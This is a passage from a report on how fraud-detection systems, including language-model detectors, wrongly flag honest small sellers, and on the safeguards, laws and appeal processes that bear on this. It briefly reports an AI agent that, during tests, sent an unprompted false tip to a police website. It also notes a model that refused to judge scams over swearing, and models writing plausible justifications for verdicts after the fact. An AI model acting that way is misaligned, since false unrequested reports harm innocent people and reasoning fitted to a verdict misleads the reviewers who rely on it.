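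Other tests used messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu and Butler, 2026) asked models whether a text looked like a scam, using 175,430 scam conversations posted on Reddit and a public collection of ordinary chats. In *Beyond Detection* (2026), models followed conversations turn by turn and could step in at any point. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used models to score public emails, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of the honest ones.

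| Test | Model | Honest cases | False positive rate | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Kim | GPT-4.1 | 243 sites | 2.88% (and 22.22% "uncertain") | 94% |
| Ji and Kim | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 243 sites | 6.17% (and 4.53% "uncertain") | 90% |
| Nakano and colleagues | GPT-4 with search tools | 1,200 sites | 1.5% | 97% |
| Lu and Butler | Llama 3.3 | About 230,000 chats | 0.5% | 93% |
| *Beyond Detection* | GPT-4.1-mini | 60 conversations | 1.7% | 50% |
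| *Beyond Detection* | Llama 3.1 8B | 60 conversations | 31.7% | 24% |
| Bista and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,911 emails | 4.0% | 94% (including spam) |

Some of these figures are rough. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged only seven sites, so its true rate of false flags on similar sites could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.8%. Llama 3.1 8B stepped in more often in honest conversations than in scams, which would make its warnings misleading, but the test included only 60 honest conversations.

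Training a model to detect fraud does not guarantee better results. Lu and Butler also tested Mistral Fraud, which its developer had trained on artificial examples of fraud, and it flagged 60.2% of the ordinary chats. GPT-5 instead missed 18.8% of the scams. It also refused to judge nearly 4% of them because of content such as swearing.

Ji and Kim compared the language models with two older detectors that look for a known brand's logo at an address that doesn't belong to the brand. The older detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 2.5% of the honest sites but missed more than half of the phishing sites. They would rarely accuse a small business that uses its own little-known logo, because the logo wouldn't match any brand they know.

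There is less evidence on newer models. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) compared Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick with Jev, a model that returns only a decision and a confidence value. Jev had the highest accuracy and precision of the four, yet its results imply that it flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate emails, or 38%. Much of this is because the models saw only the sender, the subject line and a few facts such as the number of spelling mistakes, not the message itself. The study is therefore a poor test of how well the models read email, but it is a useful warning about systems that must give a verdict with little information.

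Abnormal AI tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and says the best caught only 54% of confirmed attacks. This is weak evidence because the company sells competing email security software. None of these tests includes GPT-6, and current models may do considerably better.

### What makes an honest site look fraudulent

All seven legitimate sites that GPT-4.1 called phishing asked visitors for data, as did all 15 that Gemini flagged. The models also cited suspicious addresses and mismatched content. Ji and Kim attribute these errors to the models' limited knowledge of brands and to the page code, which they had cut down to make it fit. An institution that supplied complete pages might therefore see fewer of these errors. The reasons come from the models' own explanations, as summarised by another model, and may not be what caused the verdicts.

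A request for data is weak evidence of a scam, because every login page and order form includes one. The phrases that misled GPT-4 in ScamFerret are also weak evidence. Fifteen of its 18 false positives involved wording such as "free shipping" or promises of unusually large returns. Bad reviews also contributed, as did privacy services that many honest people use to hide their names as owners of web addresses.

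The instructions may have encouraged some of these mistakes. Nakano and colleagues gave the model a list of nine features of scam websites, including claims that something is free and "different products from common e-commerce websites". The second description would fit Dorota's shop, which sells restored accordions.

### Which honest cases the tests leave out

The 243 legitimate sites in Ji and Kim's test belonged to brands that phishers imitate. The test is good for checking whether a model can tell a real site from a copy, but it hardly tests how the model treats unfamiliar businesses.

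ScamFerret comes closer to measuring errors on small sites, because Nakano and colleagues excluded the 100,000 most popular websites and most of the honest sites they used were minor. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 honest cryptocurrency sites (8%) but only 2 of the other 1,000 honest sites, so the overall rate of 1.5% describes neither group well. The honest sites came from a web directory and a review platform, so the test could not have included a business that was on neither.

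The ordinary chats in the Reddit study are even less like the messages a small business sends. Small businesses write to customers about payments, deliveries and missed appointments, and scammers write about the same things. The false positive rate for business messages is therefore probably higher than the 0.5% for casual conversation.

Models do much worse on honest messages that are harder to tell from scams. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* tested nine models from around 2024 on 645 clean messages, some of which people had posted online because they suspected a scam. The best model recognised 58% of the messages as clean and called the rest scams or uncertain. Llama 3 8B recognised 2%. A similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 3% to 42% when the researchers added a list of common scam signs to its instructions, so its poor result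 was partly due to having so little guidance.

### Giving the model more evidence

A conventional classifier can use only the features its developers chose, but a language model can read a magazine article and connect it to a burst of orders. The best evidence that this helps comes from ScamFerret. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.5% of honest English-language sites when it saw only their front pages. When it could investigate, it wrongly flagged only 2% and caught more scams.

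Searching online has risks for small actors, since a competitor could mislead the model by posting bad reviews. But GPT-4 did not treat an absence of complaints as suspicious. In some cases it took this as a sign that a site was legitimate, a mistake that let some scams through but would benefit Dorota.

Another approach is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents or past cases and adds them to the model's instructions. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, gave ChatGPT-4 a mixture of legitimate messages and artificial scams. Adding examples of confirmed scams, labelled with their warning signs, cut the false positive rate from 17.2% to 3.5% and the share of missed scams from 7.3% to 5.8%. Chan and Chan call these results preliminary, and real scams vary more than artificial ones. Their library contained only scams, and one of unusual cases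 that turned out to be honest might help Dorota more. Most institutions could build such a library from appeals they have upheld.

Retrieval can also give the model background on the user. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) criticises existing systems as generic classifiers that have no information about the particular user. An email that looks strange to an outsider may be normal for its recipient.

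*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) found that when a language model without retrieval escalated a money-laundering alert, it was right 31% of the time, compared with 18% for simple rules. The model did worse overall than conventional machine learning. The full system, which retrieved evidence and checked the model's reasoning, did best.

*Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Dorota's situation because it tested models on 1,793 online sellers. GPT-4o with web search judged 68.5% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 74.0% when it reviewed its answers for four sellers at a time, and to 76.8% when the researchers grouped similar sellers. Comparison can show that a practice is normal in a trade, so Dorota would look less odd beside other instrument repairers than beside phone shops. Yang and colleagues compare their method to shrinkage, which pulls each estimate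 toward the group's average. The method could therefore count against her if the other three sellers in her group were fraudsters. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the mistakes were honest sellers judged to be fraudulent.

None of these experiments tested the abilities that would matter most in a difficult case. No model had to weigh invoices against a marriage certificate, and ScamFerret could look up information but could not question a site's owner. Asking Dorota why she had received eleven orders in two days would probably have settled her case.

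### Answering "uncertain"

A model that can decline to judge should make fewer false accusations, but the benefit depends on how the institution using it treats uncertain cases. An institution that blocks only the sites the model calls phishing would block 2.9% of the legitimate sites in Ji and Kim's study with GPT-4.1 and 6.2% with Gemini. If it also blocked the sites the model was uncertain about, it would block more legitimate sites with GPT-4.1 (25%) than with Gemini (11%).

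GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for 22% of the honest sites and only 5% of the phishing sites. By Bayes' rule, that answer was evidence that a site was honest, so it would be a mistake to treat it as partial evidence of guilt. Gemini answered "uncertain" for 5% of the honest sites and 7% of the phishing sites, so its answer was very weak evidence either way. An institution needs to measure these rates for its own model before deciding how to treat an "uncertain" answer.

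Someone also has to handle the cases a model labels uncertain. At GPT-4.1's rate, Dorota's marketplace would have about 221,000 of these among its 995,000 honest sellers. Models can also use the label too rarely. In the test of real messages, human experts could not classify 802 of the 2,742 messages without more information, and the model with the best overall results labeled only 23% of those 802 uncertain.

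### Choosing a threshold for a language model

A language model can give a probability instead of a verdict, but its numbers are often crude. In the test by Bista and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different scores for all the emails, with none between 0.3 and 0.7. A threshold can therefore move only in large steps, which is one reason the threshold meant to flag 1% of honest emails flagged 4%. For the same reason, the difference between Dorota's score of 82 and the marketplace's limit of 80 might be meaningless if a language model had produced the score.

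Bista and colleagues corrected this with conformal calibration, which ranks each new case against cases already known to be honest. They collected 2,000 honest emails and flagged a new one only if at most 19 of the 2,000 had scored as high or higher:

(1 + number of honest emails scoring at least as high) ÷ (2,000 + 1) ≤ 1%

With this rule, Claude's false positive rate fell to 0.8%, and the share of phishing and spam it caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's share fell much further, to 56.4%. Averaging three GPT-4o answers for each email gave finer scores and raised its share to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

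The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if new honest cases resemble the ones used for calibration. These emails came from collections published in 2003 and 2006, so an institution would need to calibrate with its own cases. The guarantee also covers only the average rate of false flags across all honest cases. Dorota's marketplace flags 4% of honest small sellers and about 0.25% of honest established ones. The average is 1%, which would satisfy the guarantee.

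The marketplace could calibrate separately for small sellers. A 1% limit needs at least 99 sellers known to be honest, and more would make it less erratic. But Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed honest cases are not a random sample. The small sellers the marketplace has already cleared may be the ones who looked most ordinary.

### Convincing reasons for a weak judgement

Language models can explain a decision in plain language, which helps reviewers and could help the accused. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people who move stolen money through their accounts. A language model writes an explanation of each alert for the analysts. In a month of live use, the system raised 302 alerts, of which 89% were worth pursuing. The old rules raised 211 a month, of which 61% were worth pursuing. That implies false alerts fell from about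 82 a month to about 33.

The three analysts said the explanations made their work easier. If they also judged the alerts after reading the explanations, a persuasive explanation could have raised the success rate without making the alerts more accurate. The bank could check this by giving some analysts only the underlying evidence and comparing their decisions with those of analysts who also read the explanations.

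A model can learn to argue for someone else's verdict. ByteDance's system for reviewing suspicious orders learned partly from past cases where experts had recorded a verdict but no reasons. You et al. had another model write reasons to fit each verdict, and people then removed reasoning that was inconsistent with it. If an expert had wrongly accused a merchant, this process would have produced a plausible case against an honest business and kept it as a training example. The system performed well in live use, so such examples may have been rare.

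One safeguard is a counterfactual check, like the one used in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*. The institution changes a fact that the model's explanation relies on and runs the case again. If the explanation cites Dorota's two surnames as the reason for suspicion, but her score stays the same when the surnames match, the surnames are not the real reason.

### The same mistake at many institutions

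Institutions that share a model concentrate their errors on fewer people, just as one marketplace does when it checks the same sellers repeatedly. Suppose three marketplaces each screen the same 995,000 honest sellers with a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly flag only about one seller. If they use the same model with the same evidence, all three wrongly flag the same 9,950 sellers, who then can't switch to another of the three.

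Real institutions fall between these extremes, because they hold different data and write different instructions. Using different models may help less than it seems. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, the better models tended to agree, and no combination of models beat the best single one. This suggests the models often made the same mistakes, though weaker models may also have made the combinations less accurate.

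Institutions can also mistake agreement with each other for confirmation. If Dorota's bank has flagged her and learns that a marketplace has too, it may treat the marketplace's flag as independent evidence even if the same model produced both flags from the same file.

### Agents that report their suspicions

An AI agent can act on a suspicion of fraud as well as express it. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim et al., 2026) describes a set of agents, designed with the Korean police, for responding to scams. When a victim reports a payment, an agent summarises the report, forwards it to the police and picks out account numbers so that banks can freeze the accounts quickly.

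That speed leaves less time to notice a mistake. If the report names the wrong account, or a dissatisfied customer describes an honest seller as a scammer, the accusation reaches the police and the bank almost at once.

An agent may also report something without being asked. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. A person wrongly reported in this way might never learn that the suspicion came from an AI.

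### The missing experiment

In the experiments with brands and universities, researchers changed the name but did not ask the models about fraud. The fraud tests used honest cases that differed in many ways. To find out whether language models wrongly accuse small and unconventional actors more often, researchers would need to vary fame and conventionality separately, in cases where they know whether fraud occurred.

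| | Conventional | Unconventional |
|---|---|---|
| **Well known** | A large retailer with steady sales | A large charity that carries cash into a war zone |
| **Little known** | A village bakery | Dorota |

Each honest case would need to be paired with a fraudulent one that looks similar on the surface. Dorota's case could be paired with a seller whose eleven orders in two days came from accomplices. Without such pairs, a model could get a perfect score by trusting everyone or by treating every burst of orders as fraud.

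Researchers can vary fame by changing the name on a file. Conventionality is harder to vary because changing the facts of a case may also change how likely fraud is, so they would have to collect real unusual cases and investigate each one thoroughly.

To distinguish reliably between false positive rates of 1% and 4%, the experiment would need about 425 honest cases in each of the four groups, or 1,700 in total, seven times as many as Ji and Kim had. It would also show which remedies work if it ran each file with and without the document that explains it, and with and without the option to answer "uncertain".

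The right remedy would also depend on the pattern of errors. If little-known actors were flagged more often however they behaved, hiding names might help. If unconventional actors were flagged more often however well known they were, the institution would need to collect explanations before judging these actors. The errors could also be concentrated among actors who are both little known and unconventional, and a test that varied only one of these traits could miss this.

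## Safeguards before a penalty takes effect

An institution that wrongly flags an honest person can still avoid harming them if it finds the mistake in time or starts with a measure it can undo. However, these safeguards also help fraudsters by giving them extra time and milder treatment.

### Human review

Human review helps only if reviewers notice when a score is wrong, and experiments show they often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The least experienced graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. A marketplace whose reviewers corrected only one wrong flag in five would still penalise 7,960 of the 9,950 honest sellers it flags.

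In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues gave fraud analysts real transactions with and without a fraud model's score. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw no score. Adding an explanation to the score recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The experiment involved few analysts, but it suggests that reviewers should look at the evidence before they see the score.

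That order would probably lead fraud reviewers to clear more fraudsters as well as more honest people. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Giving reviewers more time also helps. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied less on an AI's initial suggestion when they had longer to decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least. An employer that judges reviewers by the number of cases they close is unlikely to choose such designs. At ten minutes a case, the marketplace's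 14,450 flags would take about 2,400 hours to review.

Staff sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, whereas Dorota's reviewer has only the file that produced her score.

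People may also defer to confident advice from any source. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. The last experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the civil servants more cautious.

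An institution can measure how much its reviewers defer to an AI system's scores by adding closed cases with deliberately wrong scores to their queue. If the reviewers almost never overrule those scores, the review delays decisions without correcting many errors. MiDAS made most of its fraud findings without human review, and a reviewer who approved every finding would have produced the same results.

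### Notice and a chance to answer

Notice lets the flagged person supply evidence that the institution didn't collect, but it has to be specific to be useful. Dorota might send her identity card if the marketplace told her only that it had seen "unusual activity", whereas she would send the magazine article if it asked why she had received eleven orders in two days.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials ended welfare payments, because a recipient might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. The court weighed the harm to the person, the risk of error and how much a further procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the procedure. These rulings bind governments and not private platforms, but by the same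 test, a small seller who depends on one account has a strong case for a hearing before a penalty when most flags are wrong.

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation gives sellers like Dorota some protection. A marketplace must explain a restriction or suspension by the time it takes effect, and give at least 30 days' notice before ending its whole service to a business. Exceptions apply, including for repeated breaches. The rules may not last, because the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would repeal provisions of the regulation (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026).

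British banks must give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account opened since late April 2026. But the rule exempts accounts that a bank reasonably believes are connected with serious crime, so it gives little protection to customers whom a bank wrongly suspects of fraud. The ban on tipping off customers about reports of suspected money laundering can also prevent a bank from giving its reasons.

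The main objection to advance notice is that it helps fraudsters escape. He and Loh describe organised fraudsters as racing to take their money out before the platform freezes it, and a 30-day warning with no other restrictions would give them ample time. But if the marketplace holds the disputed money when it notifies the seller, a fraudster gains much less from the warning, and an honest seller can still answer before any permanent penalty.

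Giving reasons might also teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. He and Loh argue that a platform can safely publish some of its methods for detecting organised fraud. A gang can create thousands of fake customers cheaply, but each merchant or bank account that receives the money needs its own identity check or recruit. Gangs therefore reuse a few of these accounts, and a system that looks for this concentration is hard to evade even for people who know how it works. He and Loh acknowledge that the argument is weaker where criminals can cash out through poorly regulated cryptocurrency services.

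Other rules are easier to evade once fraudsters know them. If a marketplace announces that it flags ten orders in two days, a fraudster can stop at nine. The marketplace can still ask Dorota about her eleven orders without revealing the limit or the other signals in her score.

Explaining a penalty can also help people who broke a rule without meaning to deceive anyone avoid repeating the mistake. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that explaining a removal was associated with lower odds that the same user would have another post removed. The study was observational and did not concern fraud.

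### Measures the institution can undo

An institution that suspects one payment can often hold it without restricting the rest of the account. Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a scam. They normally have to tell the customer why the payment is delayed and what information would help resolve the matter, and they must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes.

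The deadline matters because a temporary hold can do as much damage as a ban if nobody reviews it. The Pix simulation avoided this by letting unreviewed payments through within an hour. A marketplace holding €6,200 could set a longer deadline and release the money in stages as buyers confirm that their accordions have arrived.

Limiting one function can work in a similar way. According to Sharma, Google says it normally warns people who break the rules for its Gemini or Antigravity AI services, and then disables only the service involved. Noah lost his whole account because Google's system flagged a possible hijacking, and a hijacker who controls somebody's email can reset the passwords for many other services. How much of an account to lock therefore depends on the suspected problem. A possible break-in may justify locking everything for a short time, but doubts about one advertisement don't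 justify cutting off the owner's email.

Access to data is worth preserving even during a full suspension. If the marketplace locks Dorota out, she may lose access to the buyers' messages and sales records that would clear her. The marketplace could instead make her account read-only, so that she can download her records but not sell or withdraw money.

The drawback is that a fraudster can continue through whatever remains open. Holding the money from eleven orders would not stop a dishonest seller from taking a twelfth. The marketplace could reduce this risk by also holding the money from new sales until delivery.

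### Extra verification

Most honest people can easily meet a request for more proof, but the request helps resolve some suspicions more than others. Entering a code sent to a phone, for example, does little to show whether the account's owner sells counterfeits. Criminals may also pass the check by using stolen documents or paying someone to do it for them.

Suppose the marketplace asks all 14,450 flagged sellers for a document, and 5% of the honest ones and 40% of the fraudulent ones fail to provide it. About 500 honest sellers and 1,800 fraudsters fail, so about 22% of those who fail are honest. Among those who pass, 22% are fraudulent. The check improves on the original flag, which was right only 31% of the time, but neither result proves whether a seller is honest.

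Honest people are usually more likely to fail if they have no passport, a recent change of name or no stable address. The same is true of people without a working phone number or email address, like the credit applicants Guda and colleagues described.

Face recognition can also cause false suspicion. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Britain, lost access to the app after its facial checks failed to match him. Uber later reinstated him and settled his discrimination claim in 2024. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft would make some biometric checks easier, but it includes a request that organisations confirm identity by other methods where possible.

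Manual alternatives, such as a video call, a letter or a visit to a branch, would exclude fewer people but cost more per case.

### Which measure suits which precision

The earlier calculation put the total loss from a missed fraudster at $2,000 and the loss from banning an honest seller at $4,025. An institution that counts everyone's losses can compare several measures with this formula:

expected loss = precision × $2,000 × (1 − share of fraud loss prevented) + (1 − precision) × loss to an honest seller

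The table applies it to five options. The figures for the middle three are invented.

| Measure | Loss to an honest seller | Fraud loss prevented | Best when precision is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $0 | 0% | Below 2% |
| Ask for a document | $20 | 50% | 2% to 12% |
| Hold the suspicious payments | $100 | 80% | 12% to 62.5% |
| Suspend the account during a review | $600 | 95% | 62.5% to 97% |
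| Ban permanently | $4,025 | 100% | Above 97% |

When only 31% of flagged sellers are fraudulent, the marketplace should hold the suspicious payments. Holding them for all 14,450 flagged sellers produces a total loss of about $2.8 million, compared with $9 million for doing nothing and $40 million for banning them all. A permanent ban becomes the best choice only after a check like the second, independent one described earlier, which raised the share of flagged sellers who were fraudulent to 98%.

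If the marketplace could only ban sellers or do nothing, a ban would be worthwhile above 67%. The milder measures raise that threshold to 97%, because they prevent most of the fraud while doing much less harm to honest sellers. An institution without intermediate measures will therefore ban more honest people than it needs to, even if its scores are accurate.

These thresholds depend on the invented costs, but Grab's experience is consistent with them. Signals such as a shared device or heavy coupon use are too weak to justify suspending an account, according to He and Loh. Under the table's thresholds, the coupon signal's 16% precision would justify holding a payment.

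An institution should calculate precision separately for sellers in each score range, because flags just above the threshold, like Dorota's, are usually wrong more often than average.

### Earning the authority to automate

A high score means that a case looks more suspicious than others, but the system may still be too inaccurate to act alone. In August 2026, Deng set out a procedure for deciding when it can. An institution first sets the highest error rate it will accept for each automatic action, such as approving or blocking a payment. It then investigates a random sample of cases and waits until it knows which were fraudulent. The system may take an action automatically only if the evidence shows that the error rate for that action is probably below the limit. All other cases go to a person.

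The evidence also has to be recent, because customers and fraudsters change their behaviour. The institution therefore adds an allowance for how much the error rate may have risen since the audits. In the simplest case, with one threshold, 95% confidence and no errors in the sample, the number of audits needed is:

audits = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − (limit − allowance))

If the marketplace accepts that up to 5% of its automatic bans may hit honest sellers, it needs 59 random audits without an error. If the error rate may have risen by 2.5 percentage points since the audits, it needs 119. If the rate may have risen by 5 points or more, no number of old audits is enough. At the marketplace's current precision, about 41 of 59 audited sellers would be honest, so it could not automate bans.

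Deng's tests needed far more audits because they examined many thresholds repeatedly. In one example using online payments, 85 of the system's 6,643 audited cases were fraudulent. The fraud rate among the payments selected for approval could therefore plausibly have been as high as 1.9%, just under the 2% limit. This allowed the system to approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically. Staff had to review the other 490, plus 308 randomly chosen from the approved ones.

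The system never had enough evidence to block payments automatically in that dataset. Across the three main datasets, it could do so only for bitcoin transactions, where the limit for wrong blocks was 5%. In the other two, it automated only approvals. This suggests that an institution might safely automate approvals for many honest customers long before it can safely automate penalties.

Audits take up the time of the same staff that automation is meant to free. When results took three days, auditing a random 5% of the online payments left staff handling 27% of all cases in total. Auditing 10% lowered their share to 23%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%. Slow investigations also reduce the benefit of audits, because the evidence is older when it arrives.

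The hardest part is choosing how much change in the error rate to allow for, which nobody can calculate from the scores alone. In a simulated worst case where the error rate had risen, an institution that assumed no change almost always authorised an unsafe action. One that assumed half the true change did so 61% of the time, and one that assumed the full change did so 4% of the time.

Deng simulated the audits and delays using existing data and did not test the effects on analysts or fairness. As with conformal calibration, the limit holds only on average, so protecting small sellers would require auditing them separately.

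### The law on decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. The preamble includes laws on monitoring fraud and tax evasion as examples of such authorisation. Where an institution relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

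The EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's right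 to an explanation.

A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the computer's decision without really considering it. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal ruled that Uber had used solely automated decisions to dismiss several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

Article 22 still leaves gaps for small actors. It protects individuals, so it covers Dorota as a sole trader but generally not a limited company. The right to human intervention also does not guarantee a review before the penalty, so a marketplace might freeze her money and offer a human review only afterwards.

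Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions on most legal grounds, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The act defines a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, so routinely clicking to approve should not count as review.

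The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including human oversight that takes account of people's tendency to defer to machines. The high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant or reclaim essential benefits. It also covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but specifically excludes those for detecting financial fraud. It does not mention marketplaces that ban sellers. The act may therefore protect honest benefit claimants more than honest sellers or bank customers.

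Those duties now start in December 2027 for systems on this list, instead of August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the two institutions agreed the new timetable for high-risk systems in May. The Council adopted the changes on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

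The separate proposal to amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon the article's prohibition on such decisions, which has limited exceptions. Member states dropped the change in their first compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states' June draft keeps people's right to human intervention and to contest a decision, but says an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A marketplace could then more easily justify automated bans by saying it has to check sellers for fraud.

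Member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Parliament was due to agree its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), but Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament's talks have paused because its largest party group is divided. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two sides agree on a final text.

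## Appeals: who files them, who wins and who decides

Suppose Dorota's marketplace bans all 14,450 sellers it flags, including the 9,950 honest ones. If 10% of the honest sellers appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, the marketplace restores 597 of them. Assuming no fraudster wins an appeal, the marketplace overturns only 4% of its bans, although 69% were wrong. Of the 9,353 honest sellers who stay banned, 8,955 never appealed.

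### What an overturn rate measures

The 4% is a share of all bans. An institution may instead publish the share of appeals that succeed, which also depends on how many fraudsters appeal.

| Fraudsters who appeal | Total appeals | Appeals that succeed | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 995 | 60% | 4% |
| 10% | 1,445 | 41% | 4% |
| 50% | 3,245 | 18% | 4% |

The marketplace wrongly banned the same 9,950 sellers in every row.

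A high success rate can also make an institution look worse than it is. Suppose a more careful marketplace bans 1,000 sellers, of whom only 50 are honest. If 40 of the honest sellers and 10 of the fraudsters appeal, and 36 of the honest ones win, 72% of appeals succeed. The marketplace has then overturned 3.6% of its bans, about the same share as Dorota's. An outsider could not tell from either rate that 5% of the careful marketplace's bans were wrong, compared with 69% of those at Dorota's.

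Something like this may be happening at Meta. The company estimates that fewer than one in ten of its content removals on Facebook are mistakes. But Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Both figures could be right, since people are more likely to take a case to an outside body when they have a good one. Meta may also judge its own mistakes too leniently.

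The best evidence about people who don't appeal comes from Michigan's unemployment agency, which later reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. A claimant's failure to appeal was therefore poor evidence of guilt.

### Copyright disputes on YouTube

Since 2021, YouTube has published figures on how many people dispute copyright accusations and how many win, though these figures don't cover fraud. Most of the accusations come from Content ID, a system that compares uploaded videos with works registered by a few thousand approved rightsholders.

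In the first half of 2021, uploaders disputed about 0.5% of 723 million Content ID claims and won 60% of the disputes, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Dismissed 60% Of Copyright Claims Disputed In The First Half* (2021). The most recent figures, in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, are similar. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of claims and won 67% of the disputes, defeating about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total.

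In its post *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, YouTube pointed out that uploaders dispute few claims. Many of the undisputed claims are probably correct. But in over 90% of cases the rightsholder takes advertising income from the video instead of blocking it, and an uploader who earns nothing from a video has little reason to object. Uploaders contest 9.9% of removal requests made through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the dispute rate for those claims. They have more to lose from a removal, and they may have better grounds. YouTube's staff judged more than 6% of web-form requests to be likely false claims of ownership.

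In 2024, YouTube uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims but only 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

An uploader can win without anyone deciding that the claim was wrong, because the rightsholder who made the claim has 30 days to release or uphold it, and it expires if they don't reply. For the second half of 2023, Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* attributes uploaders' wins to claims that rightsholders either released or failed to defend in time. This default helps wrongly accused people, but some uploaders who win this way will have copied the work.

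Uploaders who lose the first round can appeal, and 75% of those who did so in 2025 won. If both sides persist, YouTube puts the video back and the rightsholder has to sue. In 2025, 10,698 claims got that far, about one for every 1,200 disputes, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit. An uploader who goes to the last stage will therefore probably keep the video online, but runs some risk of being sued.

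In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records claimed to own musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a public-domain Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, which had 125,000 views. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that YouTube rejected both of her counter-notices, the formal objections to a removal, and told her to contact the copyright holder. The only supposed copyright holder was Media Nov Records, which ignored her. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from Gault's news site, according to *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (Novaknown, 2026).

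### What the DSA requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets minimum standards for appeals against online platforms, including marketplaces like Dorota's. It doesn't cover a bank that freezes an account or a benefit office that demands repayment.

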